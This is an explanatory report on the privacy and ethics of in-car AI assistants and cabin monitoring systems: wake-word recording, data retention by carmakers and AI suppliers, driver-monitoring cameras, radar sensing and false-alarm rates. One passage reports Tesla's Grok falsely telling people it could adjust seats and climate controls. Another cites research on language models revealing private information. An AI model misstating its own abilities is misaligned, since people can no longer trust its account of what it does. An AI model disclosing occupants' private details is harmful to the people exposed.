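# Privacy, data protection and ethics of in-car AI assistants that monitor occupants

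## What in-car assistants are and what they can learn about people in the car

An in-car assistant is built-in software that responds to spoken requests and can operate vehicle functions such as heating and navigation. The driver says a wake word, such as "Hey Mercedes", and asks for a charging station or a warmer seat. Many new cars also have cameras, radar and seat sensors that monitor the people inside, mainly for safety. The microphones and sensors produce cabin data, meaning audio, video, images and other readings about the car's occupants (the driver and any passengers). This data can show who was in the car, what they talked about and how they seemed to feel. Misha Rykov, who reviewed the privacy policies of 25 car brands for the Mozilla Foundation in 2023, thinks that most drivers do not know their cars collect this information, and that few could turn the collection off if they did.

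### The assistant and the two monitoring systems

People easily confuse the assistant with two other systems in the same cabin. A driver monitoring system uses a camera or other sensor and software to estimate whether the driver is drowsy or distracted. An occupant monitoring system uses sensors and software to detect who or what is in each seat and what they are doing. Neither system needs anyone to speak, so a camera may monitor a driver on every journey even if they never talk to the assistant.

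Safety ratings give carmakers a reason to use both kinds of monitoring. Euro NCAP, the European programme that tests new cars and gives them star ratings, awards points for detecting a driver's long glances away from the road, phone use, drowsiness, sleep, impairment by alcohol or drugs, and unresponsiveness. Under its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a driver monitoring system earns points only if it is on at the start of every journey and a single quick press of a button cannot turn it off.

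Euro NCAP's companion *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026) covers the other seats. Cars earn points for detecting a badly worn belt, an occupied rear seat, a passenger's feet on the dashboard, or a child left behind. The system has to detect the child directly, by sensing heartbeat, breathing or movement. Cars also earn points for including the number of occupants in the eCall message, the automatic emergency call after a crash, so at least one piece of data about passengers can leave the car by design.

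The systems have separate purposes but can share hardware. *IC3M* (2024), a study of monitoring for both drivers and passengers, describes a camera on the rear-view mirror as the typical way to record faces, and compares one rotating camera with four fixed ones for watching a driver and three passengers. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) presents a single-camera driver monitoring system whose output can also feed other decision-making software in the car. Cameras already do more than support safety warnings. Mercedes-Benz uses one in its VLE van to keep a film on the passenger's screen from distracting the driver. Because a software update can add functions without new parts, a buyer who accepts a camera as a drowsiness alarm may later find it used for something else.

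### From fixed commands to language models

*ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) traces voice control in cars to Linguatronic, a system for operating a car phone by voice that Mercedes-Benz introduced in 1996. In 2001 IBM developed the more ambitious Artificial Passenger, which was supposed to keep tired drivers awake by chatting and telling jokes. Buyers mostly got simpler systems that required them to memorise a command for each function and say it in roughly the right words. Bond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most systems still worked this way. Mercedes-Benz has described its older assistant as good at about 20 predefined tasks and brittle beyond them, according to Buntz (2025), in *Mercedes shifts from "voice commands" to "agentic copilots"*.

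An assistant built on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, doesn't need a list of commands. It generates its own replies and can handle follow-up questions, so people can talk to it in ordinary sentences. Some evidence suggests that this helps drivers. Bond and colleagues put 40 people in a driving simulator and compared a ChatGPT-based assistant with a scripted one and with none. With ChatGPT, drivers accelerated more evenly and kept their lane more steadily, and they trusted that assistant more than the scripted one. This was a small simulator study, so it is weak evidence about crashes on real roads. The topics of conversation matter more for privacy. Drivers asked about the road and for entertainment, but they also treated the assistant as if it were a person. People who are chatting give reasons and mention other people, which reveals more than a command such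 as "temperature 21".

By late 2026 several carmakers offered assistants of this kind or had begun to roll them out:

- Mercedes-Benz has the MBUX Virtual Assistant. According to Mercedes-Benz's *The new MBUX generation and the MBUX Virtual Assistant* (2026), it has a short-term memory for conversations, and the wider system makes suggestions based on the user's habits. In the new electric C-Class, face recognition can log in the driver and also the front passenger. In the VLE, people can start the assistant without any wake word.
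- BMW has rebuilt its Intelligent Personal Assistant, which dates from 2018, on Amazon's Alexa+ technology. BMW Group's *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction* gives the second half of 2026 as the starting date, first for the iX3 in Germany and the United States. Users can link the assistant to their Amazon accounts.
- Google is bringing its Gemini model to cars with "Google built-in", whose own computers run Google's software. Kim (2026), in *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android*, counts more than 100 such models from 16 brands. Existing cars get Gemini through a software update, starting with English-speaking users in the US, as Android Authority's *Google expands Gemini AI rollout to cars with Google built-in* (2026) reports.
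- The Chinese carmaker NIO launched NOMI GPT in April 2024. Evannie, in *NIO launches NOMI GPT large model*, lists an "emotional engine" among its parts, along with multimodal perception, which means combining inputs such as voice and images.

Tesla added Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to its cars in 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that Teslas already collected camera video, location, speed and records of how people use the controls.

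Gemini reaches many more drivers through Android Auto, which runs on the phone and only uses the car's screen, than through cars with Google built-in. This difference is becoming less important for privacy because Google is connecting both versions to people's other personal data. Kim describes a planned Android Auto function that answers a friend's question by searching the driver's text messages, email or calendar. In October, Google introduced its Personal Intelligence feature to Android Auto and said it would reach cars with Google built-in within months (Bonifacic, 2026, *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto*).

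Some assistants now keep what they learn. NIO's has both short-term and long-term memory, according to CarNewsChina's *Nomi GPT*. An assistant's memory is harder to get right in a car than on a phone, because several people use the car. *VehicleMemBench* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 simulated groups of three people, each group sharing one car and a history of more than 80 events on average. Language models had to carry out requests that depended on the history. When given the relevant facts, the best model left the car in exactly the right state in 91% of tasks. When it had to build its own memory by summarising the history, that fell to 65%. Newer models may do better. The histories include instructions to the car, conversations between occupants, and preferences that have nothing to do with driving. The researchers therefore assume that a useful assistant will draw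 on what people in the car say to each other.

The other big change is that assistants can combine speech with camera images and start talking unprompted. *A holistic perception system of internal and external monitoring* (2025) describes a research prototype that does this. A driver-facing camera tracks what the driver is doing, emotion recognition software infers feelings from the driver's face, and a microphone picks up sounds such as a horn. The system smooths out brief errors by taking a majority vote over successive readings. When it detects a marked change, it sends a short description of the situation to a language model, which produces a remark for the driver. In such a design, the assistant uses the driver monitoring system's camera as an input.

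Exhibits at CES, the consumer electronics show held in Las Vegas in January 2026, suggest that the industry is heading the same way. Bernama's *Bosch Unveils AI-Powered Vehicle Cockpit At Las Vegas Tech Show* (2026) reports that Bosch, a large supplier of car parts, showed a cockpit with one AI model for conversation and a second for interpreting what happens inside and outside the car. In *AI in the car*, Bosch promises an assistant that anticipates needs and adapts to the driver's routines. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *At CES, auto and tech companies transform cars into proactive companions* (2026) describes a more ambitious scenario from the chipmaker Nvidia, in which a girl gets into the back seat and the car recognises her and, without being asked, plays her favourite song because it is her birthday. The car would need to recognise the child's face or voice and have her date of birth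 and a record of her taste in music.

These were demonstrations, and products on sale are more limited. In May 2026, Volvo Cars and Google announced a demonstration of Gemini with access to a car's cameras. They used road signs and parking rules as examples, and described the camera access as a future feature that would need the driver's permission.

### What people say, what sensors record and what software infers

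In-car assistants get information about people in the car in three ways. People say some of it aloud, such as a destination or a remark to a passenger. Sensors record some without anyone deciding to provide it. *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins* (Li, Yu and Yang, 2026) lists infrared and colour cameras, microphones, radar, ultrasonic sensors, and sensors in the seats, belts and steering wheel. Software infers the rest from the words and recordings.

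Drowsiness detection infers a person's state from a recording. A camera records the eyelids, and software measures how long they stay closed. Euro NCAP treats one to two seconds as a microsleep and three seconds or more as sleep. The inference can be wrong, and inferences about emotion rest on much looser rules. At CES, Brian Brackenbury of the supplier Gentex said his company could work out how to detect almost anything in the cabin, from bad posture and phone calls to anger.

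Deleting a recording does not delete what software has concluded from it. Brackenbury told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the data stay in the car and are deleted once the system has processed the video frames, and that carmakers decide how the vehicle reacts. This protects the images but leaves open what happens to a label such as "angry" or "tired", which takes up a few bytes and is far easier to store and pass on than video.

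Carmakers can also infer information about people from ordinary data. The Mozilla Foundation reviewed 25 car brands and found that 22 mentioned making inferences about customers. Its researchers gave the example of combining someone's music, employer and routes to infer their preferences. The review shows what companies reserve the right to do in their privacy policies, which is weaker evidence than seeing what they do.

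In data protection law, personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, even indirectly. A Californian legal definition cited in Honda's policy covers anything that "identifies, relates to, describes, or is capable of being associated with" an individual. Even without a name, a vehicle identification number (VIN), which is unique to one car, may be enough to identify someone, as may a route that starts at the same house every morning. This is a reason for caution about reassurances such as the statement in Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* that, by default, the company does not associate driving data with the owner's identity or account.

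Biometric data is, roughly, information about a person's body or behaviour that lets software recognise them. A video of a face becomes biometric when software turns it into a biometric template, a numerical summary that it can compare with other faces. A heart rate usually doesn't identify anyone, though it may reveal something about health. Consent is agreement that a person gives freely, knowing what they are agreeing to, and can later withdraw.

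### Why a car differs from a phone

Consent works better for phones than for cars, because a phone usually has one user, who set it up and accepted the permissions, while a car often has one account and several occupants, most of whom have never seen a settings page. Li and colleagues distinguish owners from non-owners, meaning the relatives, friends, renters and ride-hailing passengers who use or ride in a car they do not own. Earlier research they review suggests why non-owners have less control. Renters often do not realise that a car's infotainment system can keep their personal information. Visitors to homes full of sensors hesitate to ask the host to turn something off, and a passenger who has just accepted a lift probably feels the same way.

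A person can put a phone in another room, but a passenger on a motorway can't easily get away from a car's cameras and microphones, and a child being driven to school has little say before or during the trip. People also behave in cars as they do at home. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people see the car as an extension of themselves or their house, which makes cameras and microphones there feel especially invasive. He added that many of the same technologies make drivers safer.

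### An example trip

Suppose a car's owner is driving a friend and the owner's young child. The car has a language-model assistant linked to the owner's account, a driver-facing camera, seat and belt sensors, and a radar that can detect a child's breathing. The owner asks the assistant for directions to a cancer clinic. The appointment is for the friend, but nobody tells the assistant that.

| | What they say | What sensors can record | What software might infer |
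|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The name of the clinic | Voice, face, direction of gaze, route, time of arrival | Has cancer; is tired or upset |
| Friend | Nothing to the assistant, though a microphone may pick up conversation | Presence, belt use, body size, possibly voice and face | Is a relative or close friend of the owner |
| Child | Nothing to the assistant, perhaps chatter in the back | A small body in a child seat, breathing, possibly voice | Approximate age; the owner is a parent |

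A single system does not have to hold all of this information, and some of it may never leave the car. Mercedes-Benz plans to run language models inside its North American cars without the cloud, so even spoken requests could in principle stay in the car.

The most sensitive entry in the table is also false. The owner is healthy, but a system that links the destination to the account holder has attributed the friend's illness to the owner. The friend has no account in this car through which to find the record or ask for its deletion. If the owner drives the same route every three weeks for several months, the trips will look like a course of treatment, and each one will seem to confirm the mistake.

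## How speech in the cabin is recorded, interpreted and stored

In the example trip, the owner asks for directions to a cancer clinic. Records of that request can last for years, and more than one company may hold them. The details depend on the car, so suppose this one is a recent Chevrolet with Google built-in, in which Gemini handles spoken requests. This arrangement is becoming common in the United States, where Chevrolet's parent company, General Motors (GM), planned to bring Gemini to about 4 million cars, according to S&P Global's *General Motors to update model year 2022 and newer vehicles in US*.

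### Listening for the wake word

Cars usually have an array of several microphones. A voice reaches the nearest one first, and software uses the differences in arrival time to estimate where the voice came from. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so the difference between two microphones 20 centimetres apart is at most 0.6 milliseconds. That is enough for the software to divide the cabin into seat zones and, when listening to one seat, suppress sound from the others.

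A system can locate a voice in the cabin without identifying the speaker. According to Chevrolet's *About Google Gemini*, the assistant cannot distinguish the driver from a passenger, but it can carry out a command for one part of the car. In Chevrolet's example, a passenger names the seat by asking for "the back left seat warmer", so the assistant doesn't need to work out where the passenger is sitting.

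The microphones have to run continuously for a wake word to work. In the usual design, the car holds the last few seconds of sound in a rolling buffer, working memory in which new audio constantly overwrites the old. A small program, the wake-word detector, scores how closely the sound matches a phrase such as "Hey Google". If the score passes a threshold, the assistant starts treating speech as a request. Otherwise, the audio is overwritten within seconds and never leaves the car.

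The detector can only recognise the phrase after someone has finished saying it, so a recording may begin earlier than people expect. According to DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, Google has an optional setting that lets it use people's recordings to improve its products. With the setting on, the audio can include a few seconds from before "Hey Google". If a passenger was describing test results just before the owner spoke, the end of that sentence could be recorded.

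Drivers can also start the assistant without the wake word. According to Google's help page for cars, they can use an on-screen icon or a button on the steering wheel, then wait for a tone before speaking.

In Gemini Live, a mode for longer conversations, the driver says "Hey Google, let's talk" once and then speaks freely. Chevrolet explains that this mode "leaves the microphone session open". While the session lasts, the wake word no longer separates requests from other speech in the car. Chevrolet asks users not to mention personal information such as a phone number or an address. This advice is hard to follow with an assistant that gives directions and sends messages, and a passenger talking to someone else has probably never read it.

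### From sound to action

Speech recognition software next turns the sound into text. It can run in the car, on a company's servers (the cloud), or partly in both. Chevrolet says Gemini has only limited functions offline. Tesla's version of Grok needs a Wi-Fi connection or a mobile data subscription, according to Tesla's *Grok*. Ordinary conversation with either assistant depends on sending data out of the car. Models that run entirely in the car could avoid this.

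The language model receives the text and any context the system supplies, such as earlier parts of the conversation and the car's location. It produces either a spoken reply or a structured instruction, such as setting the clinic as the destination. The car's own software carries out the instruction.

How much the model's supplier can learn about the car depends on this connection. According to Gadget Hacks, Gemini has access to vehicle data in cars with Google built-in, while the Android Auto version works only with what the phone provides. Tesla's page on Grok describes a different arrangement, in which the chatbot does not issue commands to the car and a separate, older voice system does. A Tesla driver's question about chemotherapy would therefore go to xAI, while a request for more heat would go through Tesla's own voice commands.

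Grok was still limited to conversation, information and navigation in mid-2026, according to Digital Citizen's *What Is Grok in Tesla and How Does It Work*. During a test drive that April, however, it told people that it could adjust the seats and climate controls. An assistant's own answer to a question such as "are you recording this?" may therefore be unreliable, because a language model can give a fluent reply without having any information about how the car handles audio.

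Some assistants involve more suppliers. In 2023 the chipmaker Qualcomm and the voice company SoundHound announced an in-car assistant that mixes local and cloud processing. According to Biometric Update's *Your car is a good listener. Maybe too good*, the assistant draws on more than 100 sources, including other companies' language models, and selects the most relevant response. A driver would have trouble guessing how many companies helped produce an answer.

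A spoken request for directions to a clinic may leave several records. Gemini can log the conversation. Google Maps may save the destination under its own settings, and deleting the Gemini record does not delete the one in Maps. Google also collects trip and sensor data to improve its maps. It attaches these data to an identifier that it resets regularly, and says it cannot look them up from someone's Google account. GM may also hold a record, since its privacy terms, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, allow it to collect information about conversations with AI assistants, including what users share and what they are trying to do.

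### When the assistant starts by mistake

A wake-word detector has to recognise "Hey Google" in different voices, over road noise and with the radio on. Raising its detection threshold prevents some false activations by sounds that merely resemble the phrase, but also makes it miss more real requests. Engineers can improve the detector, but at any given level of quality, reducing one type of error increases the other.

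Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers both Android Auto and Google built-in, acknowledges that Gemini may start after an accidental touch or a noise that sounds like its activation phrase. If Gemini responds, Google treats whatever Gemini picked up as a normal request. Depending on the user's settings, Google may then use it to improve its services, including the technology that reduces unintended activations.

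A simple formula gives the amount of unintended recording:

recorded time = activations per hour × hours in the car × clip length

As a hypothetical example, an assistant that activates by mistake 0.2 times per hour and records 8 seconds each time would record 60 clips, or 8 minutes of audio, in 300 hours. Three hundred hours is roughly a year of driving for many people, since Biometric Update cites a 2019 survey in which Americans averaged nearly an hour a day in their cars. If Gemini responded every time and the owner kept Google's default storage period of 18 months, the account would eventually hold about 90 such clips or their transcripts.

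Measured rates can be higher. In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television near smart speakers and in some cases observed 0.95 false activations per hour. At that rate, 300 hours would produce 285 clips, or 38 minutes of audio at 8 seconds each, though I would not apply the rate directly to cars.

The speakers were in quiet rooms, the detectors are now several years old, and a car adds road noise, a radio and passengers.

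The total is also a poor guide to how much any one clip reveals. Most clips will be mundane, but eight seconds is long enough for someone to say a name and a diagnosis. Clip length also varies, and on some of the speakers one in ten false activations lasted at least ten seconds. Open sessions can matter more, because a ten-minute conversation in Gemini Live keeps the microphone open for longer than all 60 illustrative clips combined.

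### What the companies keep

Google publishes the most detailed terms. Its main control is a setting called "Keep activity", which applies to Gemini both on the phone and in the car.

| Setting | How long Google keeps the conversation | Does Google use it to improve its models? | Can human reviewers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep activity on | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Yes, but audio only if the user agrees | Yes, a subset of conversations |
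| Keep activity off | 72 hours | No | Yes, to protect Google, its users and the public |
| Keep activity off, but the user sends feedback | Up to three years, including the last 24 hours of conversations | Yes | Yes |

The last row means that a driver who has turned the setting off may still hand over a day of unrelated conversations by reporting a wrong turn as feedback.

When Keep activity is on, Google saves the audio but by default does not use it to improve its services. It does use the rest of the saved activity, including the text, to improve services and train generative models. The default therefore protects the less sensitive part of the clinic request, because the words reveal far more than the sound of the owner's voice.

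Users can delete conversations from their Gemini activity page at any time. However, if a human reviewer has seen a conversation, Google keeps it and related data, such as location, for up to three years, even after the user deletes the original. Google disconnects conversations from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This helps, but the words themselves can still identify people. For example, "Take me to Anna's flat, she starts chemotherapy tomorrow" may identify Anna to anyone who knows her.

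Deleting a conversation from Google probably doesn't affect GM's records, because GM has a separate process. ConductAtlas directs people to GM's privacy request form or its phone line. In August 2026, GM confirmed that it would launch its own assistant later that year to work alongside Gemini (Walford, 2026, *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant*). S&P Global describes GM's assistant as tuned on the company's vehicle data. A driver with both may need to know which assistant answered to find the record.

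Tesla says that xAI processes conversations with Grok under xAI's own privacy notice, and that the conversations remain anonymous to Tesla and are not linked to the user or the car. This limits what Tesla can see, but Tesla does not promise that xAI cannot identify users. Fortune noted in 2025 that xAI's policy allows it to collect personal information. If users sign in to synchronise their history across devices, their conversations must also be linked to an account. Guest mode needs no account and so avoids that link, though people may still identify themselves by what they say.

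The American electric carmaker Rivian keeps more of the system under its own control. Its assistant runs in the company's private cloud, according to Developments Today's *Rivian is deepening the software identity of its vehicles*. Fewer companies may therefore receive the data, but Rivian itself could learn a great deal. The assistant can learn an owner's regular destinations, favourite restaurants and taste in music. Owners can also connect Google Calendar, then move meetings or text calendar information while driving, as InsideEVs reports.

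These terms are hard for car buyers to compare because Google gives retention periods in hours, months and years, while Tesla's page mostly describes who cannot see the data. A promise to keep data for 18 months may look worse than a vague assurance of anonymity, even though the promise is easier to check and act on.

### When the assistant remembers

A log records what people said. Long-term memory usually works by extracting short notes from the log, such as "prefers 21 degrees" or "visits the clinic every third Tuesday". When someone makes a new request, software selects the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the language model's input. A note can outlast the record of the conversation it came from, so people need a way to inspect and delete both. Google offers a separate memory summary for eligible users.

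Everyone in the car can hear a spoken suggestion, including people it does not concern. Suppose the owner has driven a friend to a cancer clinic several times and is now giving a colleague a lift. An assistant that learns regular destinations and speaks unprompted might offer directions to the clinic. The colleague would learn about the visits and probably conclude that the owner has cancer, even though the assistant worked as designed and there was no security breach.

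Gemini in a Chevrolet requires someone to sign in to a Google account, and it cannot tell the driver from a passenger. If a teenager borrows a parent's car and asks about a pregnancy test, the question may therefore appear in the parent's history. A passenger may also be able to find out about the account holder's appointments, if the assistant has access to them and does not check who is speaking.

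Recognising each person's voice would reduce these mix-ups. Google already does this in some of its services with a feature called Voice Match. But the assistant would then need a biometric template for everyone it should recognise, including occasional passengers. A simpler precaution would be not to speak personal suggestions aloud when the seat sensors detect a passenger, or to show them only after the owner asks.

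Google leaves much of the responsibility with the driver. In its notice, it tells users to get permission before recording other people in a Live conversation. On its help page for cars, it says that the filters for inappropriate content are imperfect and that using Gemini with children in the car is at the user's own risk. In the example trip, the owner would have to ask the friend for permission and decide for the child, preferably before the trip.

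There is little evidence on how often assistants reveal one occupant's information to another. VehicleMemBench, the memory test for shared cars, scored only the state of the car after the model had acted, so an assistant could score well and still say something private aloud. The closest evidence comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), which did not involve cars. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave language models written scenarios in which some information was private. GPT-4 revealed it in 39% of the contexts where people would not, and ChatGPT in 57%. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is now.

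### Whose speech the software gets wrong

All of these steps depend on an accurate transcript, and speech recognition doesn't work equally well for everyone. The standard measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or about seven errors against four in a 20-word request. Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, so error rates are probably lower today, but lower averages alone do not show that the gap has closed.

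Such gaps can arise when a system has learned from too few examples of an accent or dialect. Language settings can add to the problem. Chevrolet drivers must set the assistant's language to English to use Gemini, so some people will have to speak to it in a second language.

Research on voice assistants has a similar imbalance. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) covers 117 papers, mostly about assistants in the home. Of the 85 that studied people, 94% drew all or most of their participants from North America and Europe, and none drew mainly on people in China. According to the review, voice assistants also disproportionately fail people with speech, language or hearing difficulties.

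These failures affect privacy as well as convenience. When the software misunderstands someone, they have to repeat the request, which creates more recordings, and they may raise their voice or spell out a name they would have preferred to say quietly. A language model can make the error harder to notice, because it may turn a garbled transcript into a plausible request that the speaker never made. If the owner asks for a cafe and the car suggests a clinic with a similar name, the owner can correct the route in seconds, but the clinic may stay in the log for 18 months.

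## How cabin cameras and other sensors monitor drivers and passengers

A driver monitoring system usually photographs the driver's face many times a second, and software estimates where the driver is looking and how far their eyes are open. If the driver seems drowsy or distracted, the car gives a warning. The system can discard each picture as soon as the software has analyzed it, but some cars save pictures or send them to the manufacturer.

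### From an infrared picture to a warning

Super Cruise, GM's hands-free driving system, has fairly typical hardware. A small camera sits on the steering column, and infrared lights on the steering wheel illuminate the driver's face, according to GM's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* (2024). People cannot see near-infrared light, so it does not distract the driver, according to *Development of Low-Cost Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System using Eye Centre Tracking* (2026). *Blinking Beyond EAR* (2025) reports that near-infrared light also makes the pupil stand out from the iris, which helps software find the eyes as lighting changes.

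The software then places landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the eyelids. Many research systems use these points to calculate how open an eye is:

eye aspect ratio = average height of the eye opening ÷ width of the eye

An eye 30 millimetres wide and 9 millimetres open has a height-to-width ratio of 0.3. The ratio falls towards zero as the eye closes, but stays about the same if the driver leans towards the camera.

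Everyone blinks, so one picture of closed eyes means little. A common measure of drowsiness is therefore PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are mostly closed. "Mostly" usually means at least 80%:

PERCLOS = (time with eyes at least 80% closed ÷ total time measured) × 100

If a driver's eyes are that far closed for 9 seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 15%. Fifteen ordinary blinks of a tenth of a second each would give only 2.5%. The software compares the result with a threshold, sometimes along with yawning and head position. PERCLOS shows gradual fatigue well but is poor at catching a sudden microsleep. Two seconds of closed eyes add only about 3 percentage points to a one-minute score, so a system needs a separate check for long closures.

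Software detects distraction by estimating the direction of the driver's gaze from the head and eyes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one such system in detail in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The report covers two crashes of 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es that were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

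Ford's software divides the driver's surroundings into zones, such as the central screen, the side windows and the footwells. It counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking through the windscreen. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a warning on the instrument panel, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or a complete stop. Ford checks for drowsiness with a separate feature, not this camera system. That feature looks for variation in steering, so it works only when the driver is steering.

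### Recognising faces and sensing passengers

Software can locate a driver's eyes without identifying the driver. To recognise a face, it must also compare the driver's biometric template with stored ones. Subaru uses one camera system both to detect distraction and to identify the driver so that it can adjust the seat and mirrors, according to Consumer Reports' *How Driver Monitoring Systems Can Protect Drivers and Their Privacy*. Tesla says its cabin camera does not recognise faces.

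Simpler sensors cover the other seats. A pressure sensor detects weight and a switch in the buckle detects a fastened belt, though a heavy bag can look like a small passenger. Radar is better at finding a child left behind, because it can detect breathing through a blanket and in the dark. It sends out radio waves and measures how the reflection shifts as the chest moves:

phase shift (in radians) = 4π × chest movement ÷ wavelength

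Radar inside cars can operate at 60 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 5 millimetres. A chest movement of 1 millimetre shifts the phase of the reflected signal by about 144 degrees, which is easy to measure in a parked car. Measuring a pulse is harder because a heartbeat moves the chest much less than a breath does, and a moving car shakes everyone in it.

Radar protects privacy better than a camera because it does not record a recognisable face. It still collects information about people's bodies, including their breathing rate, which may indicate a passenger's age because babies breathe faster than adults. Some cars have both. The Polestar 3 has two infrared cameras to monitor the driver's eyes and four radars to monitor the cabin, according to The New World's *Your new car is spying on you*.

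Researchers have also measured pulse with electrodes in steering wheels, and a camera can detect it from the slight changes in skin colour that each heartbeat causes. Moneywise's *Ford's latest patent scans your face before you drive* reports that Ford has a patent on using cameras to monitor heart rate, scan irises, track expressions and read lips. The patent also covers comparing biometric data with police databases. Companies patent many things they never build, so this is weak evidence of Ford's plans. If Ford did add lip-reading, switching off the microphone would no longer be enough to keep a conversation private.

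### When a warning system keeps a record

In 2021, BMW, Ford, GM and Subaru told Consumer Reports that their driver monitoring systems did not record or transmit anything. Ford said its camera did not record photos or video of the driver (*Tesla's In-Car Cameras Raise Privacy Concerns*).

The NTSB obtained a photo of the driver from each of two Ford Mach-Es that crashed in early 2024. Each car's driver-monitoring system had saved the photo two seconds before impact, as Ford designed it to. The system also keeps gaze data from five seconds before a crash to one second after. Sudden braking by the driver can also trigger a recording, but only when BlueCruise is on.

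Ford may have changed the design after talking to Consumer Reports. In its 2022 Lincoln Navigator manual, reproduced in *Event Data* (2021), Ford discloses that BlueCruise may save photographs of the driver's seat area in a crash or near-crash.

The photos stayed in the cars until investigators removed the hardware, but Ford collected some of the monitoring results from a randomly selected group of cars, including these two. Its records included the time, the speed, whether the driver's eyes were on the road and whether the car had issued a warning. The last such record from the San Antonio crash was from six seconds before impact. Drivers have to agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but owners can opt out later and keep using it. Ford removes identifying details for its general analysis, but it can link records to a particular car for an investigation.

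A car can keep its cabin camera images on board but still send out a log of the driver's inattention, which an insurer or employer may find more useful than the images.

Carmakers' current terms differ a good deal:

| Carmaker | What happens to cabin images | What the carmaker can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | With BlueCruise on, a crash or near-crash can make the car save a photo of the driver | Gaze and warning data from some cars; the photo, through physical access to the car |
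| GM | A live view of the rear seats is not saved; alarm recordings go to the owner's USB drive | According to GM, none of these recordings |
| Rivian | Not shared for product development unless the owner turns sharing on | Cabin images and data derived from them |
| Tesla | The camera is off until the owner enables a feature that uses it | Short clips, if the owner turns sharing on |

The Ford entry combines the NTSB's findings with the company's US privacy notice. In the notice, Ford (2026) says it may, with consent or legal authority, obtain an image from a driver-facing camera through physical access in limited situations, such as a safety investigation.

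GM's newer camera features seem fairly protective of privacy. Accardi reports in *Of Course General Motors Has New In-Cabin Camera Technology* that owners have to plug in their own USB drive before the car can record anything. The original Super Cruise camera was even more restricted. Charles Green, a retired GM engineer who helped create the system, told Consumer Reports that it sent the rest of the car only one signal, indicating whether the driver was looking at the road.

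Rivian uses shared images to improve its safety systems and train machine-learning models, according to its *What choices do I have regarding my vehicle cameras?*. Software updates can add or remove monitoring, and Rivian used one to disable the interior cameras in some older cars.

Tesla's documents leave unclear whether it ever links cabin footage to a car's vehicle identification number (VIN). *Cabin Camera*, a page in the Model 3 manual, says that if the owner enables sharing, the car may send Tesla short cabin clips after an event such as a collision. Tesla says it does not associate these clips with the VIN. But its privacy notice also describes "Safety Event" recordings of up to 30 seconds, which the car captures automatically after a serious event and which Tesla does link to the VIN. The notice does not specify which cameras these recordings come from.

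Electrek (2021) reported that in 2021, people testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving software had to let the company collect VIN-linked cabin images after a crash or serious safety risk. The manual's wording also varies, and in another version of *Cabin Camera*, Tesla says that images do not leave the car and mentions no option to share them.

In a private Tesla, the owner's setting for sharing camera data also applies to passengers, who may not know about it. In the company's robotaxis, riders can choose for themselves whether to share camera data, and a green symbol on the rear screen shows when the camera is active, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*. Private cars could show passengers the same symbol.

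It is unclear how long Tesla keeps shared clips. In its *Data Provision Disclosure*, Tesla promises to keep data only as long as necessary but gives no fixed period.

### Why most drowsiness alarms could be false

Suppose drivers are drowsy in 1% of the minutes they spend driving. A system detects 90% of those minutes but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 10,000 minutes of driving:

- Drivers are drowsy for 100 minutes, and the system flags 90 of them.
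- Drivers are alert for 9,900 minutes, and the system flags 198 of them.

The system raises 288 alarms, of which 90 are right:

share of alarms that are right = 90 ÷ (90 + 198) ≈ 31%

The system classifies about 98% of minutes correctly, but more than two-thirds of its alarms are false because drivers are alert far more often than drowsy. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a system that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time.

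This system may still be worth having as a warning, because a false alarm only briefly annoys the driver, while missed drowsiness could be fatal. The alarms are much less suitable as evidence against a driver. Someone who was never drowsy would still set off about 360 of them in 300 hours of driving, and an employer who saw that total might conclude that the driver was dangerously tired.

Many errors have a lasting cause, such as reflections on glasses, and will happen again a minute later. Requiring two alarms in a row therefore helps less than it would if errors were independent. In that case, about 95% of double alarms would be right, provided the driver stayed drowsy throughout. Anyone who uses such a log should know the false alarm rate for the particular driver, but this is rarely possible.

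Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, warns that a false reading of impairment could get a car pulled over or even lead to an arrest. She thinks drivers should be able to contest any decision with serious consequences. They would need some record of what the camera detected, which is a reason to keep a little more data. One compromise would be to store that record in the car, under the driver's control.

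### Whose eyes the software misreads

A fixed threshold works badly because people's eyes differ. If software counts an eye as closing when its aspect ratio falls below 0.20, someone whose open eyes have a ratio of 0.32 has to close them by more than a third to reach the threshold, while someone who starts at 0.22 only has to squint slightly. *Blinking Beyond EAR* notes that blinking habits also vary with age and from person to person.

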